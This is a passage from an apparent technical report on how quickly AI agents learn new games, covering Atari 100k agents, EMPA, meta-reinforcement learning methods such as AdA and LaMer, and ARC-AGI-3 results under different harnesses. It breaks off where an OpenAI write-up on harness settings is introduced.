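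Progress has been much slower since then. Schwarzer and colleagues prefer a third kind of average, the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores. By that measure, BBF scored 104.5% in 2023, and two agents from 2026 reached 107% and 109%, according to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) and *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026). The 2026 agents' medians, 104.5% and 98%, are below EfficientZero V2's median from two years earlier.

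In November 2026 Feigenbaum and colleagues got a larger gain, from 84% to 96%, by averaging the estimates of five BBF networks. But both figures are for a low-compute setting that gives BBF a quarter of its usual updates, and the five networks took eight times as much computation as a single network.

### Planning with a learned model

EfficientZero builds on MuZero, a DeepMind agent that learns a model of the game and uses it to look ahead. It chooses each action like this:

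1. A network turns the latest screen images into a list of numbers that represents the current state of the game.
2. Another network takes that list and a possible action, and predicts the next state and any reward.
3. The agent uses these predictions over and over to build a tree of possible futures, spending most of its effort on the branches that look best.
4. At the end of each branch, it estimates how much reward is still to come.
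5. It plays an action the search favours, and trains itself to prefer that action immediately next time.

The value of a branch that is k steps long is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏv

where the r's are the predicted rewards, v is the estimate at the end, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the model is accurate, the agent can find out that a move is fatal without losing a life in the real game.

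After only two hours of play, though, MuZero had learned a poor model, and its median score was 23%. Ye and colleagues traced this to three problems.

MuZero learns its model only from rewards and from its own estimates of them, and many stretches of play have no reward. EfficientZero also compares its prediction of the next state with an encoding of the real next screen, and adjusts its networks to bring the two closer together. Because a state contains hundreds of numbers and a reward is only one, the agent can learn a lot from every frame, even when nobody scores. Without this change, EfficientZero's median score falls from 109% to 34%.

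The exact timing of a reward is also hard to predict. If the ball in Pong is heading past a player who isn't moving, anyone can see that the player will lose the point, but it's hard to tell on which frame. EfficientZero instead predicts the total reward over the next few steps. Predicting each step's reward separately lowers the median score to 55%.

The last problem is out-of-date experience. The agent learns from recordings of its own play, and the early ones come from when it was much worse at the game. EfficientZero uses fewer of the recorded rewards from older games and estimates the rest by searching again with its current skills. Without this correction, the median falls to 84%.

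DreamerV3 and similar agents practise inside their models. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that real play serves only to build the model, while the trial and error takes place inside it. This approach has generally worked less well on Atari 100k than searching ahead. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), which introduced TWISTER, called its mean score of 162% a record for model-based agents that don't search.

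### More updates and larger networks

BBF doesn't plan. Like DQN, it estimates the total future reward for each available action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It improves faster than DQN mainly because it learns much more from its recordings.

DQN updates its network once every four actions, while BBF makes eight updates per action, or about 800,000 in two hours of play. Training this often on the same recordings usually backfires, because a network can fit its poor early play so closely that it has trouble learning from better play later. BBF avoids this by partly resetting its network every 40,000 updates, about 20 times per game. Each reset returns the last layers to random values and moves the visual layers halfway towards random values. BBF keeps the recordings, so the network can relearn from everything it has seen so far.

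The resets also make it possible to use a larger network. BBF's visual network has 15 layers, compared with DQN's three, and each layer is four times the usual width. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks the larger network as BBF's most important ingredient, ahead of the extra updates and the resets. But enlarging a network without other changes can hurt performance. When Schwarzer and colleagues enlarged the network of BBF's predecessor, its performance collapsed, and when Feigenbaum and colleagues made BBF itself five times wider, its score fell from 84% to 72%.

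After each reset, BBF also gradually raises γ from 0.97 to 0.997, which makes the agent look further ahead. Its effective range is roughly 1 ÷ (1 − γ) actions, so it grows from about 33 actions to 333, or from 2 seconds to 22 at 15 actions a second.

Like EfficientZero, BBF trains its perception by predicting its own encoding of future screens, and it performs substantially worse without this. The two agents are otherwise very different, so the fact that both depend on this prediction is good evidence that rewards alone provide too little information for an agent to learn well from two hours of play.

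This relearning takes longer than the play itself. BBF needs about 10 hours per game on half of a high-end graphics chip. EfficientZero takes 8.5 hours on four such chips and 512 processor cores.

### What the averages hide

EfficientZero's mean of 194% sounds like an agent that plays twice as well as a person. Yet it scored below the tester on 12 games. Four games (Breakout, Demon Attack, Boxing and Krull) supply well over half of the total, and without them its mean is 95%. The scores Wang and colleagues list for each game give the following percentages:

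| Game | EfficientZero | BBF | EfficientZero V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1,432% | 1,281% | 1,383% |
| Demon Attack | 707% | 725% | 1,244% |
| Freeway | 74% | 86% | 0% |
| Frostbite | 5% | 54% | 25% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 15% | 26% | 29% |
| Alien | 8% | 14% | 19% |
| Amidar | 8% | 14% | 10% |
| Seaquest | 2% | 3% | 5% |
| Private Eye | 0.1% | 0.02% | 0.1% |

For the milestone, it makes sense to count every score above 100% as 100%, since being fourteen times as good as a person at Breakout doesn't make up for failing at Private Eye. EfficientZero then gets 63%, BBF 69% and EfficientZero V2 66%. The improvement after 2021 looks small, and BBF scores highest although it beats the tester on only 12 games.

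Some low scores come from the agent failing to find any reward to learn from. In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road and scores only when it reaches the other side. An agent that moves at random may never get there. The agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) averaged 13 points on Freeway over five runs, but the 95% confidence interval was 0 to 25, so probably some runs learned to cross and others never did. Private Eye has a similar problem on a larger scale, because the player has to search a whole town for clues.

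With enough practice, agents do better on some of these games. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports that its agent, Wayfarer, scored 58% on Private Eye after 200 million frames and beat the tester on Montezuma's Revenge. But on Pitfall, where the tester scored 6,464, neither Wayfarer nor any of the four agents it was compared with scored above zero.

Even on games where rewards are easy to find, giving agents two hours may be generous. The Mechanical Turk newcomers in the 2017 experiment matched the tester in Frostbite after 15 minutes and nearly did in Amidar. After two hours, the best of the three agents in the table scores 54% in Frostbite and 14% in Amidar.

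An agent that matched people on all 26 games still wouldn't reach the milestone, because it would start a 27th from nothing. DeepMind's Agent57 had the same limitation. It had to retrain for each new game, as MIT Technology Review pointed out at the time. Training one network on all the games doesn't automatically help, either. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a mean score of 110% for a single model shared across the Atari 100k games, compared with 114% for separate agents of an established type.

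### How forecasters read EfficientZero in 2021

The pseudonymous writer gwern shared the result in *EfficientZero* (2021), a post on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two sites where people discuss AI risk. Gwern found it concerning that the agent had reached human-level sample efficiency with about a day of computing on a graphics chip and without a lifetime of other games to draw on.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, replied that poor sample efficiency had been one of the strongest arguments that deep learning wouldn't be enough for human-level AI. She now thought researchers were less likely to need many more new ideas. Another commenter, Razied, was surprised that three such simple changes had made so much difference. Kokotajlo later asked what would happen if someone scaled EfficientZero up by several orders of magnitude and gave it a lifetime of varied experience.

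Others in the thread were less impressed. One complained that the paper's headline figure, 500 times less data, came from a comparison with DQN, which was already six years old. gwern roughly estimated that the most sample-efficient version of MuZero would need only 3.8 times as many frames to match EfficientZero. This assumes that MuZero's score would keep rising in a straight line, but 3.8 is a better guide than 500 to how much the new techniques contributed.

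Matthew Barnett cited a task from AI Impacts' 2016 survey, which was to outperform human novices on half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play. gwern guessed that EfficientZero would be at about 30% of the tester's level by then, again assuming that its score rises linearly with play time, and that this might be enough to beat a novice. That estimate is probably too generous. The task requires beating novices on half of the games, so the median score is more relevant than the mean, and a linear rise to EfficientZero's median of 109% gives only 18% after 20 minutes. The Mechanical Turk newcomers did far better than that in less time.

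Five years later, the predictions have a mixed record. Kosoy also thought that agents with a learned model were becoming much better than those without one, but in 2023 BBF, which doesn't plan, roughly matched EfficientZero. gwern expected that Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall wouldn't be very hard for a MuZero-style agent that sought out situations where its model's predictions were uncertain. Wayfarer's results fit that expectation for Montezuma's Revenge but not for Pitfall, though they came from a different kind of agent with 500 times the practice.

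Kosoy's main conclusion has held up better, since GPT-6 Astra now learns short puzzle games in fewer actions than most people. But Astra is a general model with very broad training, almost the opposite of an agent that starts from nothing. Forecasters who shortened their timelines because of EfficientZero were right to stop treating poor sample efficiency as a fixed property of deep learning. But the result was much weaker evidence about whether an agent could apply what it had learned in one game to another.

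### Working out the rules: EMPA

EfficientZero has to learn from pixels that the screen contains objects. EMPA, the agent that came within a factor of ten of people's learning efficiency on 79 of 90 simple games, has that knowledge built in. Tsividis and colleagues designed it to work out a game's rules and then plan with them, without training a neural network.

EMPA describes a game by listing the types of object and how they move, what happens when two types touch (one might push, destroy or pick up the other), and the conditions for winning and losing. With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. EMPA compares them by the same kind of Bayesian reasoning that Ying and colleagues describe, but it starts by giving them all equal probability, so the best description is the one that best predicts what has happened so far. If the player touches a red block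 and dies, EMPA rules out every description in which red blocks are harmless. EMPA typically touches a deadly object a handful of times, as people do, while the improved DQN does so hundreds or thousands of times.

EMPA also explores deliberately. If it hasn't yet seen what happens when two types of object meet, it plans how to bring them together, even if that takes many steps. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced this strategy with random exploration, EMPA failed badly on games that require a chain of actions, such as fetching a key to open a door.

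They measured learning efficiency as

efficiency = (levels won ÷ levels in the game) × (levels won ÷ steps taken)

In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. EMPA won all five levels in under 1,000 steps, so its efficiency is at least 1 × 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005. The improved DQN took 250,000 steps to win two levels and never won a third. Even if the step count stops at the second win, its efficiency is 0.4 × 2 ÷ 250,000, or 0.0000032, about 1,600 times lower.

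That comparison puts DQN at a disadvantage because, by design, DQN is still choosing moves at random after 1,000 actions. EfficientZero would have been a stronger baseline, but it came out four months later.

The comparison with people unfairly favours EMPA. Both people and EMPA were given the games as plain coloured blocks, without the visual clues that people normally rely on. This hurt EMPA much less because it worked from a list of objects anyway. The games also kept running while people hesitated, but paused while EMPA chose each action. The efficiency measure counts the agent's steps, which partly corrects for the difference in pace, but a person dodging a moving enemy still has less time to plan than EMPA does.

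EMPA also relies on several assumptions that its designers built in:

- Apart from their ordinary movement, objects change only when they touch something.
- All objects of one type behave alike, and the same contact always has the same effect.
- The game ends when the number of some type of object reaches zero.
- Everything that matters is visible.

These assumptions let EMPA learn a rule from one or two examples, but they also limit the games it can learn. EMPA could not represent the goal of a game that the player wins by surviving for two minutes, however long it played. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in environments that fit its assumptions less closely.

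A language model can now write the descriptions instead. In *Algebraic World Model* (2026), Claude Opus 5 started with no list of object types or rules and wrote its own for each of the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games. It cleared every level with 43% of the human baseline's actions. But in 22 of the games, the counted solutions came after earlier sessions that the total leaves out, so the figure is better evidence of efficient play than of fast learning. The agent in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026), which uses a neural model that keeps training during play, had more trouble with the same benchmark and cleared no level in eight of 20 games. Opus 5 had the advantage of already knowing a great deal about objects, goals and games from its training, whereas EMPA's designers had to write that knowledge in by hand.

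## Training agents to learn new games

Developers can use meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL) to train agents to learn new games, rather than hand-coding knowledge of games as EMPA's developers did. Cotra's thought experiment about the shooter uses this form of meta-learning. Meta-RL has produced agents that learn an unseen task in minutes, but the task has nearly always closely resembled the ones they trained on.

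### Rewarding a whole lifetime

An ordinary RL agent trains to get as much reward as it can in one attempt at a task. A meta-RL agent gets several attempts at the same task, which together make up a lifetime, and trains to get as much reward as it can over all of them. Then it moves on to a different task. The quantity it maximises is

J(θ) = average, over tasks m drawn from D, of (r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H)

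Here θ is the network's weights and D is the distribution of training tasks, such as all the mazes a generator can produce. The r's are the rewards in order, H is the number of actions in the lifetime, and γ discounts later rewards, as it does in EfficientZero. The sum continues across attempts, so a reward in the third attempt also counts in favour of what the agent did in the first.

The agent keeps its memory from one attempt to the next and loses it when the task changes. This produces two kinds of learning. In the outer loop, an RL algorithm slowly changes the weights so that the agent does better, on average, over a lifetime of attempts at one task. In the inner loop, the weights stay fixed and the agent uses its memory to adapt to the task. After training, the developer can switch off the outer loop and the agent will still learn new tasks.

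The agent does not need instructions to explore. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that an agent that gets credit for later attempts has a reason to learn about the task as early as possible.

### A bandit worked by hand

Researchers often study exploration with bandits, which are imaginary slot machines with several levers, or arms. Suppose each machine has two arms. The left one always pays 4 coins. The right one pays 10 coins every time on 30% of machines and nothing on the others, and an agent can find out only by pulling it. A lifetime is ten pulls on one machine.

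| Strategy | Average coins in ten pulls |
|---|---|
| Always pull right | 30 |
| Always pull left | 40 |
| Pull left once, then right once, then stay with the better arm | 53.4 |
| Pull right once, then stay with the better arm | 55.2 |

The last figure is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × (0 + 9 × 4). The first pull of the right arm pays 3 coins on average, compared with 4 from the left arm, but it is worth making for the information. It is best made at the start, since each pull of delay costs 1.8 coins on average. An agent with no memory can't use the information, so it can't average more than 40 coins.

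A network with memory can find the best strategy by trial and error if its inputs include its last action and the reward that followed. It starts by pulling arms at random. Sometimes it gets 10 coins from the right arm and happens to pull it again, and the RL algorithm makes that response more likely. In the same way, it learns to pull the left arm after getting nothing from the right one.

Until the network has these two habits, opening with the right arm only loses it a coin. Once it has them, lifetimes that open with the right arm average 55.2 coins, so the algorithm makes that opening more likely too. If the algorithm had credited each pull only with its own payout, the network would have settled on the left arm and stayed at 40 coins.

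The developer now freezes the weights. On a new machine, the network first pulls the right-hand arm, stores the payout in its memory, and uses it to choose the other nine pulls.

### Why the training tasks matter

Payouts are usually less clear-cut. Suppose that one arm pays out 75% of the time and the other 25%, and that each arm is equally likely to be the good one. After w wins and l losses on the left arm, the probability that it is the good one is

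3ʷ⁻ˡ ÷ (3ʷ⁻ˡ + 1)

One win raises the probability from 50% to 75%, a second raises it to 90%, and a loss after that takes it back to 75%. The general rule is Bayes' theorem applied to the question of which task the agent is in:

P(task m | experience so far) ∝ D(m) × P(experience so far | task m)

An ideal agent would update these probabilities after every action, then choose the next action with the highest expected reward over the rest of the lifetime, taking into account what that action might teach it. No other strategy can score higher on average, because this one uses everything the agent could know.

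The exact calculation is infeasible for all but the simplest tasks, but Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, notes that a network with memory can come close to it after enough meta-RL training. The network's memory comes to track whatever matters for telling the training tasks apart, without the network having to apply Bayes' theorem explicitly.

D(m) is how often each task came up in training, so the ideal learner is ideal only for that mixture of tasks. An agent trained on the 75/25 machines has learned that one arm is good and the other bad. If it then plays a machine where the left arm pays out 60% of the time and the right arm 90%, and it starts on the left and wins early, it will probably stay there, because it keeps winning more often than it loses and infers that the right arm is bad.

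Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*, found this effect in real networks. They trained some agents on machines where one arm's odds determined the other's, and others on machines where the two were independent. When tested on the other kind of machine, each group did worse than the agents trained on that kind. Smaller changes did little harm. Agents trained on 75/25 machines did about as well on 60/40 machines as agents trained on 60/40 machines.

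### The first agents with memory

Wang and colleagues worked mostly at DeepMind. In the same month, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), at Berkeley and OpenAI, published nearly the same method. Their paper, *RL²*, describes it as using a slow RL algorithm to learn a fast one. Both teams used recurrent networks, which carry a running summary of past experience from step to step.

In one of the DeepMind team's bandit problems, the most informative arm paid the least. Of the 11 arms, one paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount showing which arm paid 5. A player with five pulls earns 20.55 on average by using the informative arm first, and 11 by trying the other arms one by one until the best one turns up. The network learned to pull the informative arm once and then switch to the best one.

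Wang and colleagues also adapted a 1949 experiment in which monkeys chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food. After a lot of practice with different pairs, the monkeys needed only one choice to learn which object to pick. The network learned to do the same with pairs of photographs, including photographs it had never seen. But even with the best settings, only 43% of training runs reached the top score.

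RL² did as well as standard hand-designed algorithms on short bandit problems. On the hardest problems, with 50 arms and 500 pulls, it earned 439, compared with 464 for the best algorithm and 250 for random play. When Duan and colleagues trained the same network to imitate the best algorithm, it performed equally well, so the network was capable of the better strategy but the outer loop had failed to find it.

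They also trained RL² to find a target in first-person 3D mazes. It trained on 1,000 small layouts with two attempts at each, and they tested it on 1,000 new ones. In the best training run, successful searches took an average of 52 steps on the first attempt and 39 on the second. In larger mazes, which it had never practised, successful searches took an average of 180 steps and then 152. The agent had learned to remember where the target was, though it sometimes forgot and searched again. It did not improve further when given more than the two attempts it had trained with.

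### Learning a starting point or copying a learner

An agent doesn't have to adapt through its memory. *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017) presents MAML, which looks for starting weights that ordinary training can quickly adjust to any task in the family. For task i, the agent takes a small step that reduces its error Lᵢ:

θᵢ′ = θ − α∇Lᵢ(θ)

The outer loop then changes θ to reduce the total of Lᵢ(θᵢ′), the errors after the step. Suppose half the tasks reward an agent for running left and half for running right. MAML searches for weights from which one adjustment can make the agent run in either direction, even if it runs badly before the adjustment. Weights that already make the agent excellent at running left would be a poor starting point.

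MAML changes the weights during the new task, so it isn't in-context learning. It is also less suited to learning how to explore, because the outer loop has to estimate how data from early attempts will affect a later weight update. Most work on learning games quickly has used memory instead.

*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022), from DeepMind, showed how to train such a memory without an outer loop of trial and error. The researchers recorded thousands of ordinary RL agents as each learned a different task, from its first clumsy attempts to its last good ones. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict each agent's next action from its history so far. Because the recorded agents keep improving, the transformer must predict what a slightly better player would do next. Given a new task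 and its own history, it improves in the same way with its weights fixed.

The researchers tested the model on tasks such as finding an invisible key and then an invisible door in a 9 × 9 room. The key and door can be in 6,561 combinations of positions, and the model had trained on fewer than 2,000 of them. It reached near-optimal play and learned faster than the agents it had copied. A transformer trained only on expert play failed to learn in most of the tests, because its training data contained no examples of an agent improving.

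One result suggests a way round the problem of narrow priors. In training, the rewards on a ten-armed bandit were nearly always under odd-numbered arms, and in the test under even ones. RL² did badly in the test, but the transformer did almost as well as the algorithm it had copied. That algorithm didn't favour odd arms, so copying it was probably less likely to teach the transformer to favour them than training for reward on the same bandits.

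The method needs a memory that spans several attempts. Laskin and colleagues found two to four attempts to be enough, in experiments where no attempt lasted more than 50 actions. They name long attempts as the method's main limitation, and four five-minute attempts at an Atari game come to 18,000 actions.

### AdA

Of these agents, DeepMind's Adaptive Agent (AdA) comes closest to Cotra's thought experiment. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) trained it on billions of small 3D games. It then learned games it had never seen from the screen, in real time, within minutes.

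The games take place in XLand, a simulated world that DeepMind introduced in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021). For AdA, the team added rules about what happens when objects meet. For example, a yellow sphere near a black cube might vanish and leave a purple cube. The agent always gets a description of its goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden. In one game, it has to hold a black cube that doesn't exist yet. One pair of objects produces the cube, but another pair destroys the ingredients, so the agent has to experiment and remember the result.

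Each attempt at a game lasts 10 to 40 seconds. AdA had between one and six attempts at each game in training, and the team tested it with up to 13. The version that played alone had 353 million parameters, and one that also learned to cooperate with a partner had 533 million. Training the solo version took five weeks on 64 of Google's AI chips, which surely cost a tiny fraction of the $200 million that Cotra had guessed for a fast learner of games. If each of its 100 billion training steps was one observation, it played for about 420 years of game time.

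Three parts of the design made a large difference:

- Memory. A plain recurrent network, like the ones from 2016, failed to adapt in XLand. Networks that could look back at particular past moments succeeded, and a transformer did best.
- Choice of games. Most random XLand games are too easy or too hard to teach the agent anything. The training software therefore kept a list of 1,000 games on which the agent's predictions of its own reward had been furthest off in its last attempt, and trained it only on those. It kept testing new games and replaced the least useful ones on the list. The games became more complex as the agent improved, and it learned far more than it did from games picked at random.
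- A teacher. For the first 4 billion steps, the agent also learned to imitate a smaller agent that had already trained. Without this help, a large model did worse than a small one.

Extra attempts improved AdA's score on more than 80% of 1,000 new games from the same generator. It typically tried combinations of objects until one worked, then repeated the solution more efficiently.

The team also designed 30 games by hand and gave them to 100 people. Both the people and AdA improved over one to eight attempts, and AdA generally improved at least as steeply, especially over the first few attempts. This supports the claim that AdA learned on a human timescale, but the comparison has some weaknesses. The people had completed 23 practice games first, so they weren't new to XLand. Some reported lag, which may have lowered their scores. A score of 100% was the reward that a copy of AdA earned after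 further training on those same games, so the scale reflected what AdA could physically do.

AdA failed at one game that people could solve. Touching either of two objects destroys it, so the player has to use a third object to push them together. AdA still failed after watching a person solve it. Games that need a tool were extremely rare in its training, and Bauer and colleagues suggest that this game was too far from what AdA had practised.

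AdA also stopped improving after 13 attempts. A version that trained with up to 24 attempts and a longer memory kept improving for over 30 minutes, so part of this limit came from the training. Even AdA didn't explore more when it had more attempts left. Its score on the first attempt was the same whether it had one attempt or eight, although it could see how many remained. Not exploring more may be the best strategy in XLand, or AdA may never have learned to sacrifice an early attempt for information.

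Later in 2023, Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil still treated quick learning of a new genre as something AI hadn't yet done. AdA's results are consistent with this, since it learned new games in a single genre that it had practised for centuries.

### Meta-RL for language agents

A language model has already read about many kinds of game, so meta-RL only has to teach it to make better use of its attempts. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model, in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025). Their method, LaMer, gives the model three attempts at a task. After each failure, the model writes a note about what went wrong and what to try next. The reward from the next attempt also trains it to write better notes.

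By default, each attempt gets credit for rewards from later attempts, multiplied by 0.6 for each attempt of delay. If solving a puzzle is worth 1, a failed first attempt earns 0.6 if it leads to success on the second attempt, and 0.36 if it leads to success on the third. Ordinary RL would give the failed attempt nothing in either case.

The table shows the share of tasks that LaMer and the best of four ordinary RL methods each solved on two puzzle games and a simulated shopping site.

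| Task | Ordinary RL, first attempt | Ordinary RL, within three | LaMer, first attempt | LaMer, within three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% | 55.9% |
| Minesweeper | 52.0% | 55.1% | 44.1% | 74.4% |
| Webshop | 73.4% | 75.2% | 67.8% | 89.1% |

Ordinary RL taught the model one way to play, so another attempt rarely helped. LaMer did worse on the first attempt at Minesweeper and Webshop but improved far more after failing, as expected of an agent that has learned to explore. Training it took the same number of attempts as ordinary RL but about twice as long, because the attempts couldn't run in parallel.

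The notes mattered more than the full record of play. In Sokoban, the model solved 56.4% of puzzles with only its notes and 34.8% with only the record. Jiang and colleagues think the notes gave it more focused guidance.

They also tested LaMer on text-based household chores. After training on four kinds of chore, it succeeded at 81% of tasks that involved cooling something and 50% that involved moving two objects, neither of which it had practised. Ordinary RL scored 58% and 36%. The skills did transfer, but cooling food is much like heating it and putting it away, which the model had practised. Jiang and colleagues claim only that the method generalises to harder versions of a task and to fairly similar tasks.

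*MAGE* (2026) applies the same idea to games against other players. The agent plays the same opponent several times, writes reflections between games, and trains on its reward in the last one. It can therefore use the early games to learn how the opponent plays, even if it loses them.

### Discovering the learning rule

People wrote the outer loop's algorithm for all these agents. In *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) asked whether software could discover that algorithm too, including replacements for basic ideas such as estimating future reward. DeepMind's DiscoRL, presented in *disco rl* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025), is a much more successful version of this approach. It searches for an update rule, the procedure that turns an agent's experience into changes to its weights.

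According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), agents that used one of its rules, Disco57, beat those that used the best hand-designed rules on Atari. Their interquartile mean human-normalised score was 13.86, or 1,386%. The rule also worked on benchmarks that weren't used to discover it, including Procgen and the dungeon game NetHack. Disco103, a rule discovered using more varied environments, did better still.

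This is wider transfer than AdA showed, but only the training method transfers. An agent that uses Disco57 still has to learn each game by changing its weights, and its high Atari score doesn't mean that it needs as little practice as a person. DiscoRL is therefore weak evidence about the milestone, but it weakens one of Cotra's premises from 2020, that better learning algorithms would have to be written by hand or come from a model that learns quickly in its memory.

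### Does more variety make learning more human?

If an agent can adapt only to the kinds of task it has practised, the obvious remedy is to train it on more kinds. In the most direct test of this, Bauer and colleagues trained AdA models of the same size on a pool of either 200 million or 25 billion games. Agents trained on the larger pool scored better on unseen games, particularly those they found hardest, and the benefit was greater for larger models.

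Another experiment compared training on games in varied landscapes with training on the same number of games in a single empty room. In the empty room, performance fell once models grew beyond a certain size, while in the varied landscapes it kept improving with size. The two sets of models had different teachers, so the landscapes may not explain the whole difference.

Both experiments support the claim that variety helps, but only for new games from the generator that supplied the training games. They provide little evidence about games from outside it. XLand can produce more than 10⁴⁰ games, but it builds them from four shapes, three colours and a few relations such as touching and seeing, so even a thousand times as many combinations of these parts wouldn't include a card game.

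How far each method has ventured from its training tasks is easier to see side by side:

| Method | Trained on | Most distant test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Small mazes | Larger mazes | Found the target about 97% of the time, with less benefit from memory |
| Algorithm Distillation | Bandits that favoured odd arms | Bandits that favoured even arms | Nearly as good as the algorithm it copied |
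| AdA | Generated XLand games | XLand games designed by hand | Adapted to most, but failed when it needed a tool |
| LaMer | Four kinds of household chore | Two other kinds | Solved 81% and 50% |
| DiscoRL | Atari and other environments | Other game benchmarks | The rule worked, but agents still had to train on each game |

Sceptics can reasonably conclude that meta-RL agents recognise which member of a familiar family of games they are playing, more than they learn new games. The Bayesian account predicts this, because if D(m) is zero for some task, no evidence will persuade an ideal learner that it is in that task.

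But people also learn fastest when a game fits what they already expect, as Dubey and colleagues' altered platform games showed. Learning within a family of games is a serious limitation only if the family is small. An agent whose family included most of the games people play would meet the milestone, even if it could not learn a game unlike any of those. Real networks also generalize somewhat beyond their training, as the larger mazes and the new household chores show.

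So the disagreement is about how quickly the family grows as developers add more varied games, and these experiments can't settle it. A better test would give every agent the same amount of training, spread over 1, 5, 20 or 100 genres, and then an hour with a genre that none of them has played. If agents trained on more genres learned the new one steadily faster, there would be good reason to expect that more variety could close the gap with people. If they improved only on genres they knew, adding variety within games would look unlikely to close the gap, and general language models, whose training covers far more than games, would look more promising.

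## Testing general models on unseen puzzle games

General language models have had that wider training, and ARC-AGI-3 is the closest test so far of whether it lets them learn a new game as fast as a person. Their scores rose between March and September 2026, partly because the models improved and partly because they were allowed to keep their own earlier reasoning. People have argued about whether keeping that reasoning counts as help.

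### What the player meets

A person who opens the game s5i5 sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours, with no text to explain it. By clicking, the player discovers that some coloured patches are controls that lengthen, shorten or turn other parts of the picture. The player also has to find out what those parts are for and what ends the level.

Other games use up to five keys, with or without clicking, and there is an undo action. A model can get the same grid as text, written as 4,096 colour values. The official prompt in *ARC-AGI-3* tells the model only that it is playing a game, that its goal is to win, and how to send an action.

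The designers tried to limit how much prior knowledge a player could use. A player needs to know that objects persist and collide, that one shape can be inside another, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers or pictures of real objects, and no conventions such as green for "go". Their names are four-character codes, chosen to reveal nothing about the games. A model trained on thousands of walkthroughs therefore has much less of an advantage here than it would in Zork or Pokémon.

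Each game has at least six levels, and later ones combine rules the player has already met. Software checked that random play would win at most once in 10,000 tries. The designers were more lenient with opening levels. In one, random play wins once in 355 tries.

### Public, semi-private and private games

ARC Prize has published 25 of the games as a demonstration. It keeps 55 semi-private games for testing commercial models and another 55 fully private ones for its annual contest.

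The semi-private games pass through AI companies' servers, so ARC Prize's testing policy requires the companies to agree not to keep the data. ARC Prize also compares scores on the public and semi-private games over time, because a shrinking gap could be a sign of a leak. The fully private games are safer because contest entries run without internet access.

ARC Prize has given conflicting accounts of which games are harder. *ARC-AGI-3* says the private games are significantly more difficult for both people and AI, but the testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits *ARC-AGI-3* better, though this is only one model. In any case, developers can study the public games for as long as they like, so high scores on them are weaker evidence that a model can learn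 new games.

### From below 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now tests models with two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company and carries forward only the notes the model writes in its visible replies. The Provider Adapter harness uses the company's own memory features. It keeps the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and when the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary (compaction). ARC Prize switches off code execution and web search by default. Outside developers have also built harnesses, most of which let the model write and run programs.

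| Month in 2026 | System | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Semi-private | Standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Semi-private | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Semi-private | Standard | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | OpenAI's own, with reasoning kept | 38.3% |
| July | NVIDIA's NOOA | Public | Its own, with code | 85.1% |
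| July | Schema, with Claude models | Public | Its own, with code | 99.0% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | Standard | 49.8% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Standard | 70.3% |
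| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Semi-private | Provider Adapter | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | Semi-private | Standard | 81.2% |
| December | Tufa Labs' contest entry | Fully private | Its own, offline | 72.56% |

The March score uses the human baseline that ARC Prize adopted in April. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. ARC Prize reviewed 160 of their runs and traced the low scores to recurring reasoning mistakes, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*.

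OpenAI read that analysis and looked at its own model's runs. They gave it a different explanation.

### What the harness was throwing away

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, which puzzled OpenAI because the model had already finished Pokémon FireRed. Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders describe two causes of the low score in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

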